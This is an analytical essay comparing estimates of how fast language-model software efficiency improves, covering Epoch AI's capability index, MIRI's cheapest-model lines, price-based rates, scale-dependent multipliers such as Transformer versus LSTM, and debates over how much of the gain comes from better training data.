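The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excludes models with scores on fewer than four. The fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes are those that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if you halve every slope and double the other numbers. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0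 and its slope at 1. The public ECI uses the same approach with rescaled numbers and continually updated data.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. The rest of the paper depends on this, because a score built on an assumed relation between compute and capability couldn't be evidence for one.

One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. But when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rise in the best models' capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. This variation is small next to the fiftyfold range in the efficiency estimate, so most of the uncertainty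 must come from the next step.

### From capability to a yearly rate

That step assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability rises for each unit increase in $\ln F$, the log of compute, and $b$ is the quality of the software. If better software raises $b$ by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $\ln F$ lower by $\Delta b/k$, so the compute needed falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

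To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the best models at each date, excluding distilled ones, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

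Each family on its own gives a different answer.

| Family used for the slope | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds less capability, software must account for more of the improvement, so $b$ rises faster. Each unit of $b$ is also equivalent to more compute, because it takes more compute to produce the same gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to leave it out.

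They also tried other methods on the same kind of data. Fitting the slope to all models at once gave 2.7 times a year, which is probably too low because this method counts some of the gains from better software as gains from compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20 times a year. Comparing pairs of models that reached similar capability with different amounts of compute gave estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. A single research group can therefore get nearly the whole range of published rates by changing the statistical method.

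### MIRI's lines through the cheapest models

MIRI's method is close to that last one. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. MIRI set a threshold at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65, and did the following for each:

1. List every model that scores at least that much, in order of release.
2. Keep the first model, and then each later one that used less compute than all the models before it.
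3. Fit a straight line through the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.
4. Read the yearly fall in compute from the slope of the line.

The lines fall at very different speeds, with a yearly gain of about 9 times at a threshold of 20, 17 times at 40, and about 30,000 times at 45. The median gain is 16 times. MIRI's higher figure, 57 rounded to 60, is an average of the slopes weighted by the author's judgement. Leaving out the threshold of 45 would cut that average to about 25, so the median is the better summary.

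Each line has between two and eight models on it, and the method favors models whose compute has been badly underestimated, because they seem to have needed unusually little and so help set the line. An early version of the analysis gave rates around 200 until the author corrected the figures for a couple of such models. The rate can also be too high if the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but software had not improved that much in a week. Epoch AI's post gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with a fifth of its compute and similar performance, which extrapolates to a gain of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, in a year.

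The author tested for this by removing one model at a time and refitting the lines. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still fell by a factor of about 3,000 a year. Using only the most reliable compute estimates gave a median of 13 and a weighted average of 47. These checks suggest that the high rates don't depend on any single model, although several of the lines changed a lot when one model was removed.

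One reader of the post also objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient software with a great deal of compute, which made later models look like large improvements. The author reran the analysis without either model and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. The reader then withdrew the claim, but still thought the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. The author agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact number and pointed to the much wider interval of 2 to 200, but argued for a rate above the old figure of 3 because most of the results still exceeded it.

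The same reader pointed out that newer models have had more practice on popular benchmarks, and that many of them are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The author accepted the point about benchmarks but argued that reasoning, like the Transformer, is a new technique that counts as progress. The reader replied that reasoning uses more compute whenever the model answers a question, so training compute no longer represents all the compute a model uses.

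In MIRI's own test case, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. That is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 47 times a year. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text while taking the tests. But the two models' base versions, which had not yet had reasoning training, were also close in capability, so longer answers can't explain the whole saving in training compute.

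The two sides ended up forecasting similar rates. Both predicted the least compute needed to train a model matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp one year after its September 2025 release. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was trained with about $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The author expected $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the critic expected $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. The critic thought that even the 13-fold figure would overstate true software progress.

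### Prices measure a different kind of efficiency

The rate of 3 from Gundlach and colleagues concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. They calculated the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token anyone charged at the time, then fitted the result as a function of score and date. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

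Part of that fall comes from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running them. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about 1.3 times, which left a gain of about 3 times a year. As in MIRI's data, the rate varied with the score. Across all models, prices for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band.

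*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with Amodei's 4× a year and Epoch AI's older 3× a year. The three correspond to halving times of 7½, 6 and 8 months, respectively. Their similarity is weak evidence that any of them is right. A developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, which lowers prices but raises training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting a model's running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

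Tadepalli's paper asks whether AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up their own progress, so Tadepalli needs the rate at which running models becomes more efficient. The paper uses a weighted average that gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.2 times a year. A sixth each goes to the 2024 language-model estimate (2.7), an estimate from image recognition (2.5), and a figure of only 1.1 for improvements that help equally at every scale of compute. Leaving out the 1.1, which by design excludes most of the gains in its source, would raise the average from 2.5 to about 3. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty over whether progress would accelerate in this self-sustaining way.

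### Checking the rate with two OpenAI models

Epoch AI also compares two models from the same company. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Epoch AI plotted MMLU scores against compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, then used that relation to estimate how much extra compute the improvement was equivalent to. This gave an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over the roughly five years between the models.

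This avoids comparing companies that use compute differently, and it doesn't require fitting a line through the models that used the least compute. But it still covers only one pair of models on one test. Newer GPT models have better software as well as more compute, so scores seem to rise faster with compute than they would for a fixed recipe. The improvement then seems worth less compute, which pushes the estimate down. However, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so part of its advantage may come from extra compute used when answering, which would push the estimate up.

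Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year is higher because it tries to include gains from post-training. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and also checks the guess against two models, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer software would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the difference.

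### Catch-up rate and frontier rate

Published estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is a catch-up rate, which is how fast the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. The frontier rate is how fast better software raises the effective compute of the most advanced models. Researchers can observe the catch-up rate directly, because developers keep training models that match old ones with less compute. To observe the frontier rate, someone would have to train a model with last year's recipe and this year's compute, which companies have little reason to do.

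The catch-up rate can be higher because followers can train on the leader's outputs, know that the result is possible, and may have read how the leader got there. It could also be lower. If extra compute adds little capability near the frontier, better software may be equivalent to more compute there than at older capability levels.

*A Rosetta Stone* tries to approximate the frontier rate by excluding distilled models and looking at the best models of each period. This depends on how well outsiders can tell which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When they included the models they had classed as distilled, the central estimate fell only slightly, from 6 to 5.

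An effective-compute lead depends on each developer's own frontier rate. Suppose developer A has a sixfold lead over developer B, and B trains a copy of A's model on A's outputs with a tenth of the usual compute. On MIRI's measure, that is a tenfold gain in efficiency. But B can't use this method to go beyond A's model, so it is no closer to A in a race to build the next one. If both developers' software then improves threefold in a year and neither adds compute, A's lead is still sixfold. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how long others will take to match A's current capabilities.

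### Equal software at every company

Whitfill's 2025 note criticises the 2024 language-model fit for treating software quality as a function of the date alone. If that were literally true, Anthropic could not have had better methods than xAI in 2025, and neither could have had better methods than a university. Whitfill adds a term, $\varepsilon$, for how far a developer's use of data is above or below the average for its year. Ignoring the size of the network and the part of the loss that no model can remove, the relation becomes

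$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

The 2024 fit has no $\varepsilon$, so its estimate of software progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is too low if developers with better methods use more training data, $D$, and too high if they use less. Either is plausible, because the companies with the most data may also have the best engineers for processing it, but a company with excellent methods may already be ahead and see no reason to pay for a larger run.

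Whitfill tested how much this could matter by generating artificial losses for the real dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, with software improving at a true rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how widely Whitfill let software quality vary between developers, so they show only that the error could be large.

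There is some evidence for its direction. Experiments that keep the recipe fixed, and so avoid the problem, give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by $\beta$, the 2024 estimate would be about nine times too high. With the corrected $\beta$, effective data would double about every seven years instead of every nine months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. In Epoch AI's post, Ho accepts that the assumption is false and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal."

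*A Rosetta Stone* avoids part of the problem by estimating its slope within model families that share a recipe and by giving each model its own $b$. It then applies the slope from Meta's models to every other company's models.

Even if the average rate were exactly right, it could not show which company is ahead in software. If everyone's software improves by a factor $g$ each year and depends only on the date, the lead of developer A over developer B is

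$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = \frac{C_A}{C_B}\; g^{\,Y_A - Y_B}$$

where $C$ is now training compute and $Y$ is the release date in years. In the earlier example of A and B, A's true lead is 6, a factor of 3 from compute and 2 from software. If both models came out on the same day, the trend gives a lead of 3, because it assumes that their software is equal.

If B's model came out six months after A's, applying the trend means assuming that B's software is better. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, A appears to lead by a factor of 1.7. At a factor of 10 a year, B appears to be slightly ahead, and at 60, B appears to lead by a factor of 2.6.

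## Does an efficiency gain measured at one scale hold at another?

In the running example, developer A's software needs half as much compute as developer B's to reach any given result. That holds at every scale only because the example's two scaling curves are parallel. If A's curve is steeper, A's advantage grows as the companies add compute, and A is exactly twice as efficient at only one point on the chart.

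### The multiplier as a function of compute

Take the part of the loss that training can remove, which is the loss minus the floor that even a perfect model would have. Suppose it falls as a power of compute under both recipes, with slope $p$ for the reference software and slope $q$ for the newer software:

$$L_{\text{ref}}(C) = a\,C^{-p} \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = b\,C^{-q}$$

A developer trains the newer recipe with compute $C$. The reference recipe would match it with compute $E$, where $aE^{-p} = bC^{-q}$. Solving for $E$ and dividing by $C$ gives the multiplier:

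$$M(C) = \frac{E}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p-1}$$

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and $M$ is constant. If $q$ is larger than $p$, $M$ grows with compute. If $q$ is smaller, $M$ shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1, where the newer software is worse than the old.

Small differences in slope have a large effect over many factors of ten in compute. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) reports slopes for networks trained to process speech: 0.167 for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and 0.197 for Transformers. The exponent $q/p-1$ is then 0.18, so every tenfold increase in compute raises the Transformer's multiplier by a factor of about 1.5. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, so someone who tested only small networks would have concluded that the Transformer was worse.

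A multiplier quoted at some amount of compute should specify which recipe's compute that is, since the two recipes use different amounts to reach the same loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses the standard Transformer's compute. The gain from its best recipe, which enlarges the network during training, grows with scale and reaches 1.55× at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

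The same issue affects the line Ho and colleagues fitted to relate capability to the logarithm of compute. They assumed that better software raises the whole line without changing its slope $k$. In an appendix, they acknowledge that progress might change $k$ instead, in which case the compute saved would depend on the level of capability. Testing this requires frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and they left it for future work.

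### One lead, two sizes

Suppose A's software has a multiplier of 2 over B's when A trains with $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 5 when A trains with $10^{27}$. If the multiplier follows a power law, it is $M(C) = 2\,(C/10^{26})^{0.4}$, where $C$ is A's training compute in FLOP. A's lead then depends on both the amount of compute and whose software is used as the reference.

| A's training compute | B's training compute | Lead against B's software | Lead against A's software |
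|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | A by 2 | A by 1.6 |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ | A by 5 | A by 3.2 |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | A by 50 | A by 16 |
| $10^{26}$ | $10^{27}$ | B by 5 | B by 3.2 |

In the third row, A's run is equivalent to $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP with B's software, which is 50 times what B used. With A's software as the reference, A's effective compute is the $10^{27}$ FLOP it used. B's is the amount A would need to match B's model with A's software, about $6.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the lead is 16 times.

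Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. With its current software, B would need 50 times as much compute to catch up with A, while A could match B with a sixteenth of its own compute.

The choice of reference recipe can increase the measured lead even when both developers use the same software. Suppose B copies A's recipe and keeps training with $10^{26}$ FLOP while A uses $10^{27}$. Against the recipe they now share, A leads by a factor of 10. Against B's old recipe, A's effective compute is $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP and B's is $2\times10^{26}$, so A leads by a factor of 25. The second lead is larger because the shared recipe's multiplier over B's old one is 5 at A's scale but only 2 at B's.

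Going from 2 to 5 over one factor of ten is steep, but there is a real case that is about as steep.

### Transformers against LSTMs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose tests of single components came up earlier, also compared whole recipes at a range of sizes. The MIT researchers trained three kinds of language model on web text:

- a modern Transformer
- a "retro" Transformer, which undoes four improvements made since 2017
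- an LSTM of the kind in use just before the Transformer

The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training, was tuned for both the Transformers and the LSTMs across the range of model sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

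The combined gain of 7.9 in those earlier tests is the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, the advantage is 29. The fitted slopes are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes the Transformer about 27 times as much compute and the LSTM nearly 100 times as much. The exponent in $M(C)$ is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

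The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same slope, which suggests that the four later improvements help by about the same factor at every scale. Adam's advantage over SGD, the older method of adjusting parameters, also looked constant. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* describes constant improvements as more common than improvements to the slope. The leading developers all train Transformers, so many of the differences between their recipes may also be constant across scales, but nobody has published a test of this at their scale.

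### How far the line is extended

The MIT researchers fitted their slopes to results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upward. Their largest Transformer run took about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP by the six-FLOP estimate, so the fit covers a little more than one order of magnitude. They then extended the lines to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, almost five orders of magnitude beyond that run. Even their estimate for 2017, a 77-fold advantage for the Transformer, lies outside the range they tested.

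At $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, all the changes they considered add up to a gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. It breaks down as follows:

| Change | Gain | How the gain depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Grows, because the slopes differ |
| Rebalancing network size and training text | 3.7 | Grows at large scale, with no simple change of slope |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Assumed constant |

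On a log scale, the top two rows account for 88% of the total. The rebalancing replaced 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues to put most of any extra compute into a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 advice was close to right at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but gets worse at larger ones. The 3.7 comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, though for many models it is uncertain whether they did.

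The total of 3,360 is not robust. The first version of the paper had slightly smaller measured gains, 6.3 and 26 instead of 7.9 and 29, but a larger total, 6,930, at the same $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Its estimate for the runs of 2025, at around $10^{23}$ FLOP, was 21,400. The sensitivity analysis in the revised version gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

By the formula, if the LSTM's slope were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the Transformer's advantage after a millionfold increase in compute would be nearly four times smaller. A better-tuned LSTM could plausibly have a slope like that. The MIT researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that an extensive search for better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is well supported, since Droppo and Elibol found the same with speech, but any particular estimate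 of that advantage at $10^{22}$ FLOP is unreliable.

### Progress with no new software

A scale-dependent gain can make software seem to improve when it hasn't changed. A developer might train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with about four times as much compute each time. Its multiplier would grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but would stay at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

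Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's first version to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold if compute rises as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency doubles every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

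Forethought thinks the MIT researchers may still have understated scale dependence, because they treat mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2. Two other papers estimate gains of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. The two estimates differ widely, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale.

Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training text helps at small scale, helps less as compute grows, and eventually does harm. A developer whose advantage lies in that kind of data work would see its multiplier shrink as it trained larger models. Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, grow with scale, but it knows of no study that has measured this.

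### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues sorted techniques into compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent advances, which help little or do harm at low compute but give large gains at high compute. Based on published results, they classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

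In a Transformer, attention lets each token draw on other tokens. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, which saves operations on long texts. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, mainly when the finished model is running. The compute-independent group contains layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to steady its training; rotary embeddings, which record word order; and FlashAttention, which runs the same attention calculation faster on a chip.

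They tested these techniques, except the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, by training small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps each version needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
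| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary embeddings together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their grouping, because the compute-dependent techniques improved with size and the compute-independent ones helped at both sizes. But the combined gain of the compute-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it is hard to call the gains at the two sizes "similar". Two sizes so close together also can't show how the gains change over several orders of magnitude.

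The gains reported for the two compute-dependent techniques also conflict with the paper's definition of a gain. In the larger model, both techniques reached a lower loss than the unmodified model did at any point in its run, so their gains should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96. Counting steps also ignores the reduction in compute per step, which is the purpose of sparse attention. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about scale dependence, and the case for it rests on the published results and the MIT slopes.

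### Can small experiments find the large gains?

Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, drew a stronger conclusion in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argued that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and estimated that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. If he is right, a hardware lead tends to turn into a software lead, because a developer with more compute is better placed to discover the best software.

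Critics replied that this history is wrong. The papers that introduced the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used final runs of about $10^{19}$ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a few hours and which is about seven orders of magnitude below the largest runs of 2025. The initial discoveries probably took less compute. The critics argued that a gain that grows with scale can still be easy to find at small scale if it grows predictably. They also pointed out that multi-query attention mainly makes models more efficient to run, which a training experiment doesn't measure, and that anyone could have worked out its benefit for large models in advance.

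Josephson had already replied to a similar point from Tom Davidson, who led the paper on compute-equivalent gains. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few companies could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson called this fair but thought it overlooked how much larger "small" experiments have become. A leading company's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers have.

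The MIT experiments support the critics' view that a growing gain can be detected in small runs. The difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM showed up in runs of about $10^{17}$ FLOP or less, which a university can afford. But predictions from the same runs leave the total gain at frontier scale uncertain by a factor of more than 70. The critics also concede that the unpublished techniques of today's companies may be much harder to predict from small runs than the famous ones, which were unusually easy to spot because they were large, single improvements.

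Even if developer B finds a scale-dependent technique through small experiments on the same day as developer A, the benefit to B depends on the size of the run in which B uses it.

### When the old software can never catch up

Some forecasters imagine a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. One doubling under that paradigm would raise effective compute by a factor of 1,000 if measured against today's software, but by a factor of 2 if measured against the new software. The larger multiplier is enormous but still defined, because today's software could in principle reach the same result with enough compute.

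It stops being defined if the old software levels off. Suppose the old recipe has a loss of $2.0 + c^{-0.1}$ and the new one $1.9 + c^{-0.1}$, where $c$ is compute in some convenient unit. The new recipe is better by exactly 0.1 at every amount of compute, but its multiplier explodes:

| Compute with new recipe | Loss | Compute the old recipe needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 2.90 | $2.9$ | 2.9 |
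| $10^3$ | 2.40 | $9.3\times10^3$ | 9.3 |
| $10^6$ | 2.15 | $1.6\times10^8$ | 160 |
| $10^9$ | 2.03 | $7.4\times10^{15}$ | 7.4 million |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.00 | None is enough | Undefined |

The old recipe approaches a loss of 2.0 without ever reaching it. The formal definitions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leave the multiplier undefined beyond that point. People sometimes call it infinite, but then two developers who had both passed the old recipe's limit would both have infinite effective compute, and the measure couldn't rank them even if one were far ahead.

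A lead that is undefined against one reference can be defined against another. Suppose A trains the new recipe and B the old one, both with compute of $10^{10}$, and A reaches a loss of 2.0 while B reaches 2.1. A's lead is undefined if B's software is the reference. If A's software is the reference instead, B's loss corresponds to compute of about $9.8\times10^6$, so A leads by a factor of 1,024. This calculation works because A's recipe can reach any loss that B's can.

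If company A's model can read images but its recipe could never learn speech, and company B's model can process speech but its recipe could never learn images, neither recipe can serve as the reference for a test that includes both. The comparison then needs a recipe that can learn both, or separate measures of the lead in images and in speech.

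## Is a gain from better software interchangeable with a gain from more hardware?

In the formula $E = M \times C$, ten times the chips and ten times the software efficiency each give a developer ten times the effective compute. Two developers who got there by these different routes have models that, by definition, do equally well on the test used to set the multiplier. But the developers can differ in how their models do on other tests, what the models cost to run, whether they needed someone else's model to reach that performance, and how fast they improve afterwards.

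### How much of the multiplier is data?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, the kinds of material used in benchmarks. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he thinks came from large AI companies.

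Millidge gave no detailed evidence and called his case "theoretically just vibes". He proposed testing it by training an old recipe and a new recipe with the same compute, each on old data and on new data.

For *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) picked one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, moving from 2019 to 2025 data improved efficiency by 12.0×, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe improved it by 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

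Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a model effect plus a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 44, while the joint improvement they report, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. The separate gains therefore probably overlap, as with the component tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

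Hans Gundlach, a co-author of that paper, is more sceptical about data in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He starts from Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The replication matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion for the original. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times, while the replication went through its text once, so some of the saving comes from having more distinct text. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2- to 4-fold gain. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

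The value of good data also depends on the hardware. Forethought's point about filtered text comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which tested five standard ways of filtering a 670-million-token sample of raw web text. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text, given enough training. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text might overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, so filtering should still help at today's scale.

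### The same lead, with different models

Data aimed at certain tasks raises the multiplier on those tasks. The Pile, one of the collections that Patel and Han used, mixes web text with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. Models trained on it did much worse on their tests than models trained on an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Patel and Han think that what a model learns from patents or code helps little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English, and they expect quite different data to work best for coding tests.

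Better software can improve some capabilities more than others, which is a problem for the claim that hardware and software gains are interchangeable. In the running example, A has three times B's training compute and a multiplier of 2. Suppose A got that multiplier from excellent code data, so that it is 4 on coding and 1 on general knowledge, with a geometric mean of 2. The formula implies that B can catch up by using six times as much compute, which would give it $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP and a multiplier of 1 on everything.

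| Task | A's effective compute (FLOP) | B's effective compute (FLOP) | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $1.2\times10^{27}$ | $6\times10^{26}$ | A by 2 |
| General knowledge | $3\times10^{26}$ | $6\times10^{26}$ | B by 2 |
| Average | $6\times10^{26}$ | $6\times10^{26}$ | Neither |

The average is correct, and it would mislead anyone who cared about, say, a model's skill at writing software that breaks into computers.

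### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides language-model progress into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, heavily revised in February 2026. The first is the core learning algorithm. He guesses that improvements to it since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself with well-chosen settings, have added less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to the smaller changes in the MIT experiments, and perhaps another 2 to everything those experiments left out.

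His second category is techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is engineering that fits a training run to particular chips, whose gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. The fourth is better data. The fifth is changes that he thinks don't translate well into efficiency, such as handling images, using tools and reasoning at length before answering.

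Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a mix of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy trained it for $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the factors might multiply to 600:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Where effective compute counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Nowhere, since it changes the price of a FLOP |
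| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Efficiency multiplier |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | Training compute |
| Better data | 8 | Efficiency multiplier |

Only the factors of 5 and 8 belong in $M$, so a 600-fold fall in cost corresponds to an efficiency multiplier of about 40. Byrnes offers the split as a plausibility check and says he didn't scrutinise it.

Gundlach's numbers for a similar period are larger. He used results from a public competition in which entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The winning entries imply about a 30-fold gain since 2019 with the data held fixed, and about a 300-fold gain when he includes better data and better use of it. He warns that some of the winning tricks may not work on larger models.

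Several readers objected to Byrnes's first version. The longest reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, whose writer says the AI model Claude drafted most of it, made three points:

- Byrnes had allowed up to 20 times for chip-level engineering, but published figures for the share of a chip's theoretical speed that large runs achieve went from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in 2024 and 2025. That is less than a doubling.
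- The MIT experiments tested about six innovations, while recent open models use dozens more. One of them, an optimizer called Muon, is worth about 2 by itself.
- Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and without distillation or data aimed at the test.

Byrnes accepted much of the first two points. He rewrote the section on engineering and raised his guess for learning algorithms from 3–5 to about 10. He didn't accept the third, because Gopher's advantage may have come from its training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books as the other two models' data. Neither side can settle this without retraining the models.

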